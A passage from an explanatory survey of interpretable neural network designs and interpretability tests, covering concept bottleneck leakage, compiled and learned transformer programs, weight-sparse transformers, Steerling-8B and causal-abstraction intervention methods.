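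Each species also has its own list of labels, so a complete list identifies the species. If we apply the leakage formula to the whole list at once, it always gives 0, even if the scores leak information, because the true labels already contain all the information about the species. Rounding the scores does little to prevent leakage either. Saralajew and colleagues trained a simple classifier to identify the species from a concept bottleneck model's scores, and its accuracy was 69.0% with the original scores and 68.5% with rounded ones.

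When classifiers were given the true concepts for each photograph instead, the best one identified only 37.5% of the birds. This isn't a strict limit, because the labels are noisy and a network might pick up finer differences than "yes" or "no". But it is so far below the usual 70% or more that the concepts alone probably don't explain these models' accuracy.

To find out where the rest comes from, they restricted how much of the photograph each concept score could use. The network scored every small patch separately and kept the highest score for each concept. They then trained a simple classifier to predict the species from the concept scores alone.

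| Area available to each patch score | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the image | 95.8% | 72% |
| 33×33 pixels | 90.4% | 43% |
| 17×17 pixels | 84.0% | 32% |
| 9×9 pixels | 76.2% | 16% |

With 33×33 patches, species accuracy fell to roughly what the true concepts support, so much of the species information seems to come from a wider view of the bird or its surroundings. Small patches also make some real concepts, such as wing shape, harder to recognise, so lost species information does not explain the whole drop. Adding joint training to the 33×33 network raised species accuracy to 55% but cut concept accuracy to 71%, which fits the suspicion that joint training improves answers by weakening the concepts' meaning.

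Even the patch-based network often relied on the wrong part of the image. With species-wide labels, its highest score was near the correct part of the bird for 80% of head concepts but only 18% of body concepts. The head is a good clue to the species, so the network also used it to predict the colour of the belly and wings. With labels for each photograph, the figures were 59% for head concepts and 46% for body concepts.

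The audit also tested a concept embedding model, a popular design that gives each concept a list of numbers as well as a score. When Saralajew and colleagues blurred the part of the bird that a concept refers to, the concept's score fell by only 0.034 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Blurring a random area lowered it by half as much. Yet blurring the relevant part changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases, even though the scores that were supposed to explain the prediction hardly changed.

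### Concept layers added after training

To avoid labelling concepts by hand, some researchers freeze a trained network and insert a concept layer before a new final layer. They train the concept layer on a different set of labelled images, or on labels from a model that handles both images and text. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) shows that such a network can be accurate even if its concepts are meaningless.

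In one experiment, researchers replaced the concepts with random combinations of the frozen network's values. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, the model was nearly as accurate with these random "concepts" as with the same number of meaningful ones. For example, if the frozen network produces two values, a and b, the random concepts might be 2a + b and a − b. Neither has a meaning, but their sum is 3a, so the final layer can recover a and then b. With enough random combinations, it can reconstruct everything it needs, whatever the concepts are named.

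Schmalwasser and colleagues then used drawings with a known shape, colour and texture, such as a red striped square. The drawings belonged to 36 classes, and the correct rule for determining the class from the concepts was known. The team compared a learned final layer with one that applies this rule.

| Source of concept labels | Concept accuracy | Learned final layer | Correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
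| Same kind of drawing | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Same, with 25% random errors | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| Very different images | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| Grounding DINO, an object detector | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The learned final layer was always right, so its accuracy could not show whether the concepts were correct. Applying the correct rule made the problem visible, because that rule works only if each concept matches its name. With Grounding DINO's labels, the rule was barely more accurate than guessing, which would be right about 3% of the time. Concept accuracy was still 85%, probably because most concepts are absent from any one drawing, so a network can miss the ones that are present and still score well.

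Random errors in the labels did little damage because they tend to cancel out during training, but systematic errors don't. If the labelling model reports a boat whenever it detects water, the "boat" unit will learn to detect water. Grounding DINO was trained on natural photographs, so simple shapes on a white background were a particularly unfair test, and its labels for photographs may be much better.

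When the concept labels come from a different set of images, designers can check for transfer problems without labelling anything new. They can train a classifier to tell the two sets apart using the frozen network's values. If the classifier separates them easily, the concepts may not transfer. In the experiments with drawings, the correlation between how easily the classifier separated two sets and how badly the concepts transferred was above 0.9.

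## Transformers that run a readable program

A concept layer shows which concepts a network has identified in an image, such as "has wings", but not how it computed them from the pixels. Some researchers want to make the whole computation readable in transformers, the type of network behind current language models.

A transformer splits a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and stores a list of numbers for each token's position. In *attention*, each position selects other positions and copies information from them. The network computes a query, a key and a value for every position, each of which is a shorter list of numbers. The better position i's query matches position j's key, the more of j's value goes to i. Position j's share is

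exp(qᵢ·kⱼ) / Σ exp(qᵢ·kₘ),

where the sum runs over every position m that i can draw on. If one key matches far better than the rest, the network practically copies that position's value. If several match equally well, it averages them. A component that does this is called an attention head. After each attention layer, a feed-forward layer processes every position separately. Both kinds of layer add their results to the position's list, where later layers can read them.

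### Compiling a program into a transformer

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind (*Tracr*, 2023) built a compiler that translates human-written programs into transformer weights. The programs are written in RASP, a small language that Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav designed in 2021 to match what transformers can do. Its `select` operation compares positions and marks the pairs that pass a test, and `aggregate` averages a value over the marked positions. Together they correspond to an attention head.

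This program counts how often each letter of a text occurs:

```
same = select(tokens, tokens, ==)
count = selector_width(same)
```

The first line marks every pair of positions that hold the same letter, and the second counts the marks for each position. For "abbc", the result is 1, 2, 2, 1.

We can turn the first line into attention by giving each letter its own place in the list of numbers, with a 1 for the letter that is present and 0 for the others. We then choose weights that make q·k equal 100 for identical letters and 0 for different ones. A matching position gets e¹⁰⁰ times the share of a non-matching one, so attention splits evenly among the matches. Large weights produce a clean yes or no, as they did in symbolic firing.

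Counting is harder because attention averages, and the average of two 1s is the same as the average of one. Tracr compiles the count into an attention layer followed by a feed-forward layer. One way to do this is to put a marker at the start of the text, make every position select it too, and copy a 1 from the marker and a 0 from each letter:

| Position | Selected positions | Average | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
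| a | marker, a | 1/2 | 1 |
| b | marker, b, b | 1/3 | 2 |
| b | marker, b, b | 1/3 | 2 |
| c | marker, c | 1/2 | 1 |

The feed-forward layer only has to convert an average of 1/n into a count of n − 1.

The program accurately describes the network because the network was built from it, and each variable in the program represents what its name describes. Researchers can therefore use compiled networks to check whether an interpretability tool recovers a program they already know. But someone has to write the program, and Lindner and colleagues doubt that anyone will ever compile a full language model.

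Even a little training can stop a compiled network from matching its program exactly. Compiled networks are wasteful because each variable has its own dimensions, so Lindner and colleagues trained a matrix to compress the variables into fewer dimensions, keeping the other weights fixed. The training penalised changes to each layer's output as well as wrong answers. A compressed sorting network was almost perfectly accurate, but the average similarity between its layers' outputs and the original's was only about 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match. It seemed to store each item's target position as a single number, while the original had a separate dimension for each possible position. The program still outlined the network's steps fairly well but no longer described them exactly.

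### Learning the program from data

In *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) worked in the opposite direction, training a transformer on examples and then converting it to Python. They restricted the network in advance so that the conversion always works. Deep distilling also turns a trained network into code, but it has to search for patterns in the weights.

In a *Transformer Program*, each attention head reads one named variable as its query, one as its key and one as its value, and writes its result to a new variable. A rule pairs each possible query with exactly one key, and the head copies the value from the nearest position with that key. Other heads count matches, and feed-forward layers are lookup tables with two inputs. During training, each choice is a mixture of options in which one gradually comes to dominate, much as in the logic-gate networks.

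The learned program can be easy to read, as in this small example. The input alternates letters and numbers, such as "a1b2b2a", and the network has to output the number that followed the final letter when it appeared earlier, which here is 1. One attention head copies the previous token to each position, so the position holding the 1 also stores an "a". A second head finds a position that stores the current letter and copies the number from it. The program made no mistakes on the test set.

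The programs for harder tasks were much longer. The table gives the accuracy on individual output symbols and the length of the code after automatic pruning. Inputs had at most eight symbols, or 16 for the bracket tasks.

| Task | Example | Symbols correct | Lines of code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count each letter | abbc → 1221 | 100% | 160 |
| Count letters that are equally common | abbc → 2112 | 98.4% | 423 |
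| Sort | cbab → abbc | 99.8% | 635 |
| Rank letters by frequency | abbc → bac | 75.7% | 666 |
| Reverse | abbc → cbba | 99.8% | 713 |
| Check two kinds of brackets | ({ }) → PPPT | 99.1% | 733 |
| Check one kind of bracket |()) → PTPTF | 99.3% | 892 |

In the bracket tasks, T means that the brackets so far are balanced, P that they could still become balanced, and F that they can't.

By comparison, Tracr's sorting program has four lines, though it can't handle duplicates. Friedman and colleagues examined a smaller learned sorting program of about 300 lines and found that it relied on various rules of thumb. One head looks for a 1 when filling the first places in the answer and for a 4 when filling later ones. If it finds a 1, a 1 becomes more likely in the first two places. The last step adds up the learned weights for all such clues and picks the symbol with the highest total. Friedman and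 colleagues acknowledge that the longer programs can be complicated and unintuitive, and suggest treating them as collections of readable features instead of as single readable algorithms.

They also trained programs on ordinary text. A Transformer Program trained to find the names of people, places and organisations in news articles had an F1 of 76.1, compared with 70.5 for a standard transformer. The program was more likely to label a word as a place if the previous word belonged to a group that includes "at" and "In". This group, which the program learned from data, also contains "Saturday" and "match", so a reader who labelled it "prepositions" would be wrong about which words the program responds to.

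Accuracy fell when Friedman and colleagues increased the length of the inputs and the number of different symbols to 16. In the worst case, the programs were more than 50 percentage points less accurate than standard transformers. The main problem seems to be that training doesn't find suitable programs even when they exist. A short program can reverse a list of any length, but networks trained from random starting weights got only about 24% of the symbols right. When the researchers set the attention rules and the choice of variables by hand, training found the rest, and two out of three runs reached 99.9%.

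### What reading the code explains

An answer can be wrong even when most of its symbols are correct. Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026), in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, trained new programs and also measured how often the whole answer was correct. Their best initial program for ranking by frequency got 82.9% of the symbols right but only 16.5% of the answers. For addition, the figures were 75.1% and 2.7%.

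Their counting program had a perfect test score, but when given seven 4s, it returned "six". The code shows that the program counts seven correctly, but its list of possible answers stops at six because no training example had seven as its answer. Lee and colleagues then tried every permitted input on a similar program and found only 42 failures among 335,922, so a random test of 2,000 inputs would usually miss them all. After they added larger counts to the training data, five retrained networks got every input right.

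The ranking program was harder to understand. For the input 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, the correct answer is 4, 3, 1, but the program put 4 in second place as well. Lee and colleagues traced this to a head that correctly counts four 4s:

| Score for second place | Answer 3 | Answer 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything except this count | 15.894 | 15.797 |
| Contribution of this count | −8.584 | −1.445 |
| Total | 7.310 | 14.353 |

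Without the count, the program would have answered 3. So the step does what its name describes, but the learned weights use its result badly. Every number in this account is faithful, and the account explains this mistake. But Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't recover the full ranking algorithm, so it's unclear how well a reader could predict the next mistake without running the code.

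The code also describes only the final, discrete network. Partway through training, one addition network got 90.5% of answers right while its choices were still blended, but the program extracted from it got only 14.2%. Better training data and settings eventually raised the accuracy of extracted addition programs to 76.3%.

### Removing most of the weights

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained a nearly standard transformer but forced most of its weights to be zero. A zero weight is a missing connection, so each neuron has few inputs and outputs. This discourages the network from spreading a concept over many neurons. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero, and they gradually reduced the number they kept. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

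The models learned to predict Python code. Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible continuations, such as closing a string with a single or double quotation mark. They then looked for the smallest *circuit* that could do each task. A circuit is a set of neurons and other internal values, with the connections between them. An algorithm gave each value an on-off switch and adjusted the switches to keep both the error and the number of active values low. Switching a value off froze it at its average over the training text, so it no longer carried information about the current input. The target error was 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right continuation a probability of about 86%.

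These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, "dense" models that predicted code equally well. The search selects circuits that work without the rest of the network, so the fact that they work alone isn't independent evidence that the full network uses them. Gao and colleagues therefore also removed the circuit and left everything else, and the model became much worse at the task.

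The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron as its key and the second as its value. The head can therefore copy the opening mark's type to the last position, where the model predicts the matching closing mark.

Another circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. One head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a second head checks whether the average is high enough for a nested list. With 20 tokens, a flat list with one open bracket gives an average of 0.05 and a nested list with two gives 0.10, so a threshold of 0.07 separates them. But a nested list that is 40 tokens long also has an average of 0.05, so the circuit should wrongly close it with one bracket.

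Gao and colleagues confirmed that the full model makes this mistake on long lists. They also made it close a flat list with two brackets instead of one by adding a code comment with extra open brackets. Their understanding of the circuit let them predict errors on new kinds of input, which is unusually good evidence that the understanding is correct. Dense models of similar ability also made the long-list mistake, so the circuit may reveal something about ordinary transformers too.

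These were favourable cases, though, because Gao and colleagues chose the three circuits for looking simple and spent about a day interpreting each by hand. The six main values in the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, so they may have other roles. The circuits also don't consistently pass a stricter test called causal scrubbing, which swaps values that the explanation treats as equivalent and checks whether the output stays the same.

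*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tested one of these models without starting from a particular task. It found that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights could be explained individually, which wasn't true of the dense models it examined.

The main drawback is that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of similar ability, partly because current chips are built to multiply full blocks of numbers. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights was more capable and easier to interpret, but Gao and colleagues found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. They don't expect the method to produce a readable frontier model.

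They suggest using sparse models to study dense ones instead. In an early experiment, they trained a sparse model together with "bridges" that translate between its internal values and those of a dense model. They changed the sparse model's value for the type of quotation mark and translated the change to the dense model, making it much more likely to output the other mark.

### A concept layer at 8 billion parameters

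*From Found to Designed* (2026) observes that researchers still mostly find concepts in language models after training instead of designing them in. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) surveys the exceptions and lists sparsity and alignment with concepts among five design principles. Models with concept layers have reached a much larger scale than weight-sparse models.

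Guide Labs' Steerling-8B has 8 billion parameters and is probably the largest language model of this kind. The company's announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), calls it the first inherently interpretable language model, although OpenAI's sparse models came out three months earlier and are readable in much finer detail. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) explains that the model learns to fill in hidden tokens and has a concept module between the transformer and the final layer, which scores possible words. To train the module, the researchers built a library of over 33,000 concepts and a separate model that labelled more than a trillion tokens of text with them.

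Each word's score is the exact sum of the module's contributions. For example, the score for "verdict" might be 4.0, with 2.0 from "law", 0.5 from "crime" and 1.5 from outside the named concepts. People can also strengthen or suppress a concept to change what the model writes.

Madsen and colleagues report that Steerling's average benchmark score is within about 10% of those of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power in training. This comparison doesn't isolate the concept module's effect on performance, because the amount of training differs too. In more informative scaling experiments, they trained models with and without the module over a thousandfold range of computing power. The module reduced performance slightly, and the reduction didn't grow with scale. Larger models also predicted the concept labels more accurately and relied more on the concepts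 for their output.

These are the developer's own results, on measures it chose. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) includes a Steerling-type network in its experiments, but that network has only about 6 million parameters, too few to test the claims about scale. Better prediction of the labels shows only that the model agrees more closely with the labelling model, which may have systematic errors. A concept's value can also carry information beyond the concept itself, and splitting the score into exact parts wouldn't reveal this.

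A forum post about the release, also titled *Steerling-8B*, objects that training a model to match labelled concepts could make it look interpretable even if the concepts have no causal effect on its decisions. The concepts do affect the word scores, which are computed partly from them. But the transformer may already have determined the next word before its output reaches the concept module. The concept "law" would then accurately describe the word "verdict" without explaining why the model was about to write it.

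The concept module is only 4% of Steerling's parameters, and most of the computation happens before it. That probably explains why Steerling has so little overhead, while the sparse models, which people can trace down to single connections, have so much. Neither design has produced a large language model readable from input to output. Madsen and colleagues expect the module's share to fall below 1% in the largest models, which would reduce the overhead further but leave more of the network outside the part people can read.

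## Testing by intervention whether a network follows the stated steps

Suppose a network adds three numbers, and its designers say that it first computes a + b and then adds c. Even if its answers are all correct and one of its internal values always equals a + b, it may not follow those steps. It might add a to b + c somewhere else and never use the a + b value. The numbers we see in a normal run would be the same either way, so we have to intervene by changing the a + b value and checking whether the answer changes by the same amount.

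### Deleting a value

In the simplest intervention, researchers delete a value by setting it to zero, or by freezing it at its average over many inputs, as Gao and colleagues did with their sparse transformers. If accuracy collapses, the network needed that value. *Understanding AI from the Inside* distinguishes this test of *necessity* from a test of *sufficiency*, in which researchers copy a value from one run into another and check whether this transfers the behaviour.

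Deleting a value doesn't show what it stands for, because deletion would ruin the answers whether the value held a + b, only a, or the whole sum.

Replacing activations with zero or their average can also put the network in a state that no input produces. If a and b are whole numbers from 1 to 9, a + b is never 0. The average sum, 10, is possible, but a network might have a separate unit for each of the 17 possible sums. Averaging would then leave all 17 units slightly on, which no input does. If the answers got worse, we couldn't tell whether the later layers needed the missing information or failed because the activations they received were unusual.

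Scores based on deletion also depend on how researchers delete the material. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) cites a survey that found such methods highly sensitive to seemingly insignificant choices.

### Swapping values between runs

An *interchange intervention*, also called activation patching, replaces a value inside the network with the one the network would compute for a different input. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) note in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that this keeps each value within the range that real inputs produce.

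The *base* input is (1, 2, 3) and the *source* input is (4, 5, 6), so the normal answers are 6 and 15. We run the network on the source, record its value for a + b, which is 9, and substitute it for the corresponding value when we run the network on the base. A network that follows the stated steps then adds c from the base and outputs 9 + 3 = 12. If the rest of the network doesn't use the value, the answer stays at 6. If the value holds the whole sum, the answer is 15.

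An answer of 12 is weaker evidence than it looks, though. Every number in the source is 3 more than its counterpart in the base, so swapping any two of them adds 6. If the value actually held b + c, the answer would be 1 + 11 = 12 as well. The source (2, 4, 7) is a better choice because every possibility gives a different answer:

| What the swapped value contributes | Answer |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 |
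| a | 7 |
| b | 8 |
| **a + b** | **9** |
| c | 10 |
| a + c | 11 |
| b + c | 12 |
| a + b + c | 13 |

Sometimes several units hold one value together. Geiger and colleagues describe a hand-built network with two units that compare a pair of inputs, each 0 or 1. One unit turns on if the first input is larger and the other if the second is larger, so the inputs are equal when both units are off. Suppose the pair is (1, 0) in the base and (0, 1) in the source. The inputs differ in both cases, so a swap should not change the output, and swapping both units doesn't. But if we swap only the first unit, both units are off and the network treats the pair as equal. To test the claim properly, we have to know which units hold the value together.

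### Causal abstraction

The theory behind these tests is *causal abstraction*. It starts from an *alignment*, which *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) defines as an assignment of network values to each variable in the algorithm, with a function that translates between them. If L is the network and H the algorithm, the algorithm is an abstraction of the network when

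τ(Run(L after intervention i)) = Run(H after intervention ω(i)).

Here τ translates the network's state into the algorithm's variables, and ω translates a change to the network into the matching change to the algorithm. So if we change the network, run it and translate the result, we should get the same result as if we had made the matching change to the algorithm and run that. Geiger and colleagues propose this as an account of what it means for any physical system, including a brain, to carry out a computation.

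Researchers cannot try every intervention on a large network, so they measure *interchange intervention accuracy*. *PLOT* (2026) defines it as the fraction of pairs of base and source inputs for which the network's output after the swap matches the algorithm's.

The score needs a baseline. If the algorithm's answer is yes or no, and half of the swaps leave that answer unchanged, a value that an accurate network does not use at all will still score 50%. The score also measures only the final output, not the algorithm's other variables, as *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) points out.

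An average can also hide where an explanation fails, just as a perfect test score hid the failure of Lee and colleagues' counting program on counts of seven. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) therefore divide the inputs into regions where an interpretation passes or fails the swap tests, and look for what distinguishes them.

Swaps can also produce strange states, because each value comes from a real input but the combination might not. If a network stores a + b in two places and we swap only one, the two copies disagree, which never happens in normal use.

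### Training a network to pass the test

Swaps can also be part of training. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) introduced a method in which designers write down an algorithm, choose which units should hold each of its variables, and penalise the network when its output after a swap differs from the algorithm's. If the network outputs 6 after our first swap, the penalty pushes it towards 12. Gradient descent can lower this penalty only by making the chosen units carry a + b and later layers use it.

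This is stricter than Subramanian and colleagues' targets for individual modules, whose outputs the rest of the network could still ignore.

The main theoretical result is that if the penalty reaches zero, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, as *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025) explains. In practice, training uses only a sample of the possible swaps and the penalty rarely reaches exactly zero, so designers still need to test the network on new pairs. The paper also warns that the results can depend on which units the designers assign to each variable.

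### Matching any network to any algorithm

*Causal Abstraction* (2023) observes that a trained network's weights don't show whether it follows a given algorithm. Researchers therefore have to look for the units when nobody has chosen them in advance.

A common search method, *distributed alignment search*, uses gradient descent to find a reversible map that rewrites a layer's values as new variables. Researchers swap some of these variables, then convert the result back into ordinary values that the network uses to continue its computation. The original method allows only rotations, in which each new variable is a weighted sum of the layer's original values.

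Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the map can be any reversible function. They prove that a perfect match between the network and the algorithm then always exists, as long as five assumptions hold:

- It is possible to list all the inputs one by one, even if the list is infinite.
- Different inputs produce different values in every layer.
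- In every layer, some set of values leads to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

The first four are reasonable for most networks that researchers study. The consequence is easiest to see in a network that has memorised every sum and never computes a + b. Each input still produces its own pattern of values, so the map can work like a lookup table. It translates the pattern for (1, 2, 3) as "a + b = 3, c = 3" and the pattern for (4, 5, 6) as "a + b = 9, c = 6". The swap gives "a + b = 9, c = 3", which the map translates back into a pattern that makes the network output 12. The network therefore passes the test even though only the map contains the algorithm.

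Their experiments confirm that such maps can be learned. In one task, a small network receives four lists of four numbers. It should answer yes if the first two lists match and the last two also match, or if neither pair matches. Even with random, untrained weights, the network reached more than 80% interchange intervention accuracy under the most powerful map.

The other task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The algorithm checks the order of the names and chooses the person who isn't giving. The language models had between 31 and 410 million parameters, and untrained models of every size scored 100% on the intervention test. None of these untrained networks could do its task, so the problem occurs even when the fifth assumption doesn't hold.

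However, one of the three algorithms that Sutter and Minder's team tried on the lists stayed near 50% even with the powerful maps. They attribute this to the limited size of their map. The "any algorithm" claim therefore means that a suitable map exists, though researchers may not be able to find it.

One response is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations. In the largest language model, linear maps came close to a perfect match only after full training, and their accuracy rose roughly as the model's did. That seems like the right behaviour for a test. But Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that they can't formally justify the restriction, and there is evidence that networks store some information non-linearly.

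A better response is to test the map on different kinds of input. The maps worked on new sentences with familiar names, but their accuracy was low when the training and test sentences used different names, as we would expect if they had memorised how to handle particular names. An ordinary test set therefore isn't enough to detect this kind of memorisation.

Geiger and colleagues also think that generalisation and prediction are the best way to approach these questions. They point out that philosophers encountered a similar problem long before. If any mapping from physical states to computational ones is allowed, the claim that a system carries out a particular computation becomes trivial.

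### Linear maps can mislead too

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that even linear maps can find steps that a network doesn't take. It uses a grammar rule that no competent language model follows, in which "man" takes a singular verb and "woman" takes a plural one ("The man next to the counter is", "The woman next to the counter are").

Suppose a layer holds two numbers. The first, g, is −1 for a man and 1 for a woman, and nothing that chooses the verb uses it. The second, n, is −1 for a singular subject and 1 for a plural one, and it alone determines the verb. Now we apply the linear map u = g, v = n − g, and copy u from the woman's sentence into the man's:

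| | u | v | g | n | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man (base) | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | is |
| Woman (source) | 1 | −2 | 1 | −1 | is |
| Man with the woman's u | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | are |

When we convert back, n = u + v = 1, so the verb becomes plural. The map makes gender appear to control the verb by connecting two things that the network keeps separate.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues found maps like this in a real language model. Their second example is more worrying than the absurd rule, which would fool nobody, because it tests a plausible theory. Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from 2024, adds two-digit numbers with about 99% accuracy, and it might do this by storing whether to carry a one. If it does, copying the stored value from 18 + 11 = 29, which needs no carry, into 27 + 64 = 91, which needs one, should change 91 to 81. Rotations alone couldn't find such a variable reliably, but a slightly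 more flexible linear map could.

They then deleted the two dimensions the map had identified. The model's accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.1% after deleting random pairs of dimensions. So the supposed carry could control the answer, but the model's accuracy barely depended on it. The same signal could also shift the answer by amounts other than ten, which a real carry would not do.

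The model may still have a carry variable. It might store one non-linearly, and language models can sometimes compensate for a deletion. But deletion revealed a problem that swaps had not revealed, so both tests are worth using.

### Many explanations for one network

Even if we restrict the maps, more than one account may pass the test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) used networks small enough to check nearly all the possibilities. Their main example computes XOR with two hidden layers of three units each.

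They first looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that compute XOR perfectly when the rest is removed, and found 85. They then counted the ways to interpret each circuit's units as logic gates, and found 45,543 in total, an average of 535.8 per circuit.

A unit can have several interpretations because its values are graded. Suppose it outputs 0.1 when both inputs are false, 0.4 when one is true and 0.9 when both are. The unit computes AND if only 0.9 counts as true, and OR if 0.4 also counts. The other units in the circuit rule out some combinations of interpretations, but usually not all.

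Méloux and colleagues also started from an algorithm and looked for it in the network. XOR can be built from simpler gates in many ways, such as "a or b, but not both" and "a without b, or b without a". They tested two algorithms and found that both could be placed in the network with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, in a total of 159 ways.

The problem got worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect placements from 8 to 3,700. No network had only one circuit interpretation. The numbers fell when a network had to compute several logic gates at once, but only up to about four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

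Some of these accounts are easier to rule out than the totals suggest. A circuit that works alone may do nothing in the full network, so deleting each one from the network, as Gao and colleagues did with their own circuits, might rule out many of the 85. Deletion wouldn't show which interpretation of the same units is correct, however.

### Does it matter if several accounts work?

Méloux and colleagues say that it may not matter if several explanations fit the same network, provided we only want to predict or control it. Classical mechanics has rival formulations that make identical predictions, and physicists use whichever is more convenient. A similar disagreement arose over distributed alignment search. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues warned that its swaps might work through pathways that are dormant in normal use. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied, in part, that the resulting explanations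 can still be used to predict and control the model's behaviour.

A finite set of tests can't establish that two accounts of a network agree about every input and every intervention that anyone will ever try. If they did, choosing between them would make no practical difference. The carry variable in Llama correctly predicted the effects of swaps, but using it to predict the effect of a deletion would have given a badly wrong answer. Likewise, two accounts of a driving network might agree until someone retrains part of it or gives it a new rule.

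*Explanation Multiplicity*, which builds on Méloux and colleagues' work, measured whether the alternative circuits it found were functionally interchangeable, and they weren't. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends showing all equally good explanations instead of reporting an arbitrary one. That would be more honest, but 45,000 explanations of an XOR network wouldn't help anyone understand it. The same paper acknowledges that a correct explanation can be too complex to provide insight.

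These counts come from tiny networks, and Méloux and colleagues accept that larger ones trained on richer data may behave differently. They argue, reasonably, that anyone who thinks the problem disappears at scale should show that it does.

### Neurons as reasons

In *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, Hornischer and Leitgeb (2025) treat each neuron in an ordinary network as a reason for or against statements such as "the image shows a 3", and calculate how strong a reason it is. This lets them interpret the network without looking for an algorithm.

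They run the network on a sample of images and record the neuron's output for each one. They then multiply the probability of each image by e raised to that output, and rescale the results to add up to 1. The neuron's strength as a reason for a statement is

½ log(odds after ÷ odds before),

where the odds are the probability that the statement is true divided by the probability that it is false. For example, take four equally likely images, two of them 3s. If a neuron outputs 2 for both 3s and 0 for the others, the odds of a 3 rise from 1 to e², and the strength is 1. If the neuron outputs the same number for every image, the strength is 0. A neuron can be a reason for several statements at once, so the method copes with polysemantic neurons.

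Like the readable a + b at the start of this section, these strengths describe only when a neuron is active. Hornischer and Leitgeb therefore checked them by intervening on a network that classified over 99% of MNIST digits correctly. For each digit, they took the 20 neurons in one layer that were the strongest reasons against it and set each neuron's output to its average output minus three times its current output. For every digit except 1, this changed the network's answer every time.

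Turning a correct answer into a wrong one is fairly easy, so the other test is more informative. It changed the 20 strongest reasons *for* a chosen digit on images of other digits, to try to make the network report the chosen digit. This worked about 60% of the time for seven of the ten digits. Training the network to have stronger reasons raised the success rate to between 60% and 80% for all ten.

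In a small language model that classified film reviews, changing ten values turned "positive" into "negative" in 97.9% of cases and "negative" into "positive" in 98.6%.

The weakness of these tests is the size of the changes. If a neuron's average output is 1 and its current output is 2, m − 3a is −5, which may be far outside its normal range. To make the language model write more negatively, the researchers set some values to 20 times their average. The results show that the chosen neurons can influence the answer in a predictable direction, but swapping values between real inputs would be better evidence that they do so in normal use.

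### When the algorithm is known in advance

The problems with maps and multiple explanations arise mostly because researchers search for an account that fits. If a network is interpretable by design, its designers have already said what each unit is for. They can test that claim directly, without a map that could be adjusted until the network passes. Compiled transformers are the clearest case because the program exists before the network.

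Swaps suit designed networks particularly well because the stated algorithm predicts an exact answer for each swap. They can also reveal problems that don't show up in ordinary accuracy. In the leaky network that scored "has wings" higher for robins than for penguins, copying a penguin's score to a robin should change nothing, but the network would switch its answer to "penguin".

A car that confuses pedestrians with red lights would also fail. Suppose the base image shows an empty road and the source image shows a pedestrian but no red light. If we copy the value named "pedestrian" from the source into the base, the rule requires the car to stop. But this car gave that value a low score, so it drives on. The test needs a few labelled images because someone has to know what the source image contains.

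A swap can also test an explanation of an essence neural network. A simple explanation of the 3×3 stripe network is that the top-row neuron fires because the top row beats every column. To test this, we use a base image with a white top row and a source image with a white middle row. We keep the top row's three comparisons from the base and replace the other six with those from the source. If the simple explanation is right, the neuron will still fire, because the top row still beats every column.

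In the full algorithm, however, each of the other six comparisons has a weight of −2, and the middle row has just won three of them. The total is 3 − 2 × 3 = −3, which is below the boundary of −1.5, so the neuron stays off and the simple explanation is wrong. An image with both rows white produces exactly these comparisons, so the state we created isn't artificial.

Tests can be inconclusive even when the algorithm is known. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that agreement under intervention may still leave open where in the network each variable sits. Designers should therefore choose the units before testing and change only those. They should also delete the same units, in case the network has another route to the answer. In small networks with discrete inputs, they can try every possible swap instead of a sample.

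Units that output only 0 or 1 make the results easier to interpret, because there is only one place to divide their values into true and false. That removes the ambiguity between AND and OR in the XOR network. The essence neural networks that read digits have graded units, but swapping the outputs of individual differentia neurons between two digits would still test the comparisons, which Blazek and Lin's deletions did not test.

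## Reasoning that language models write out, and what readers learn from it

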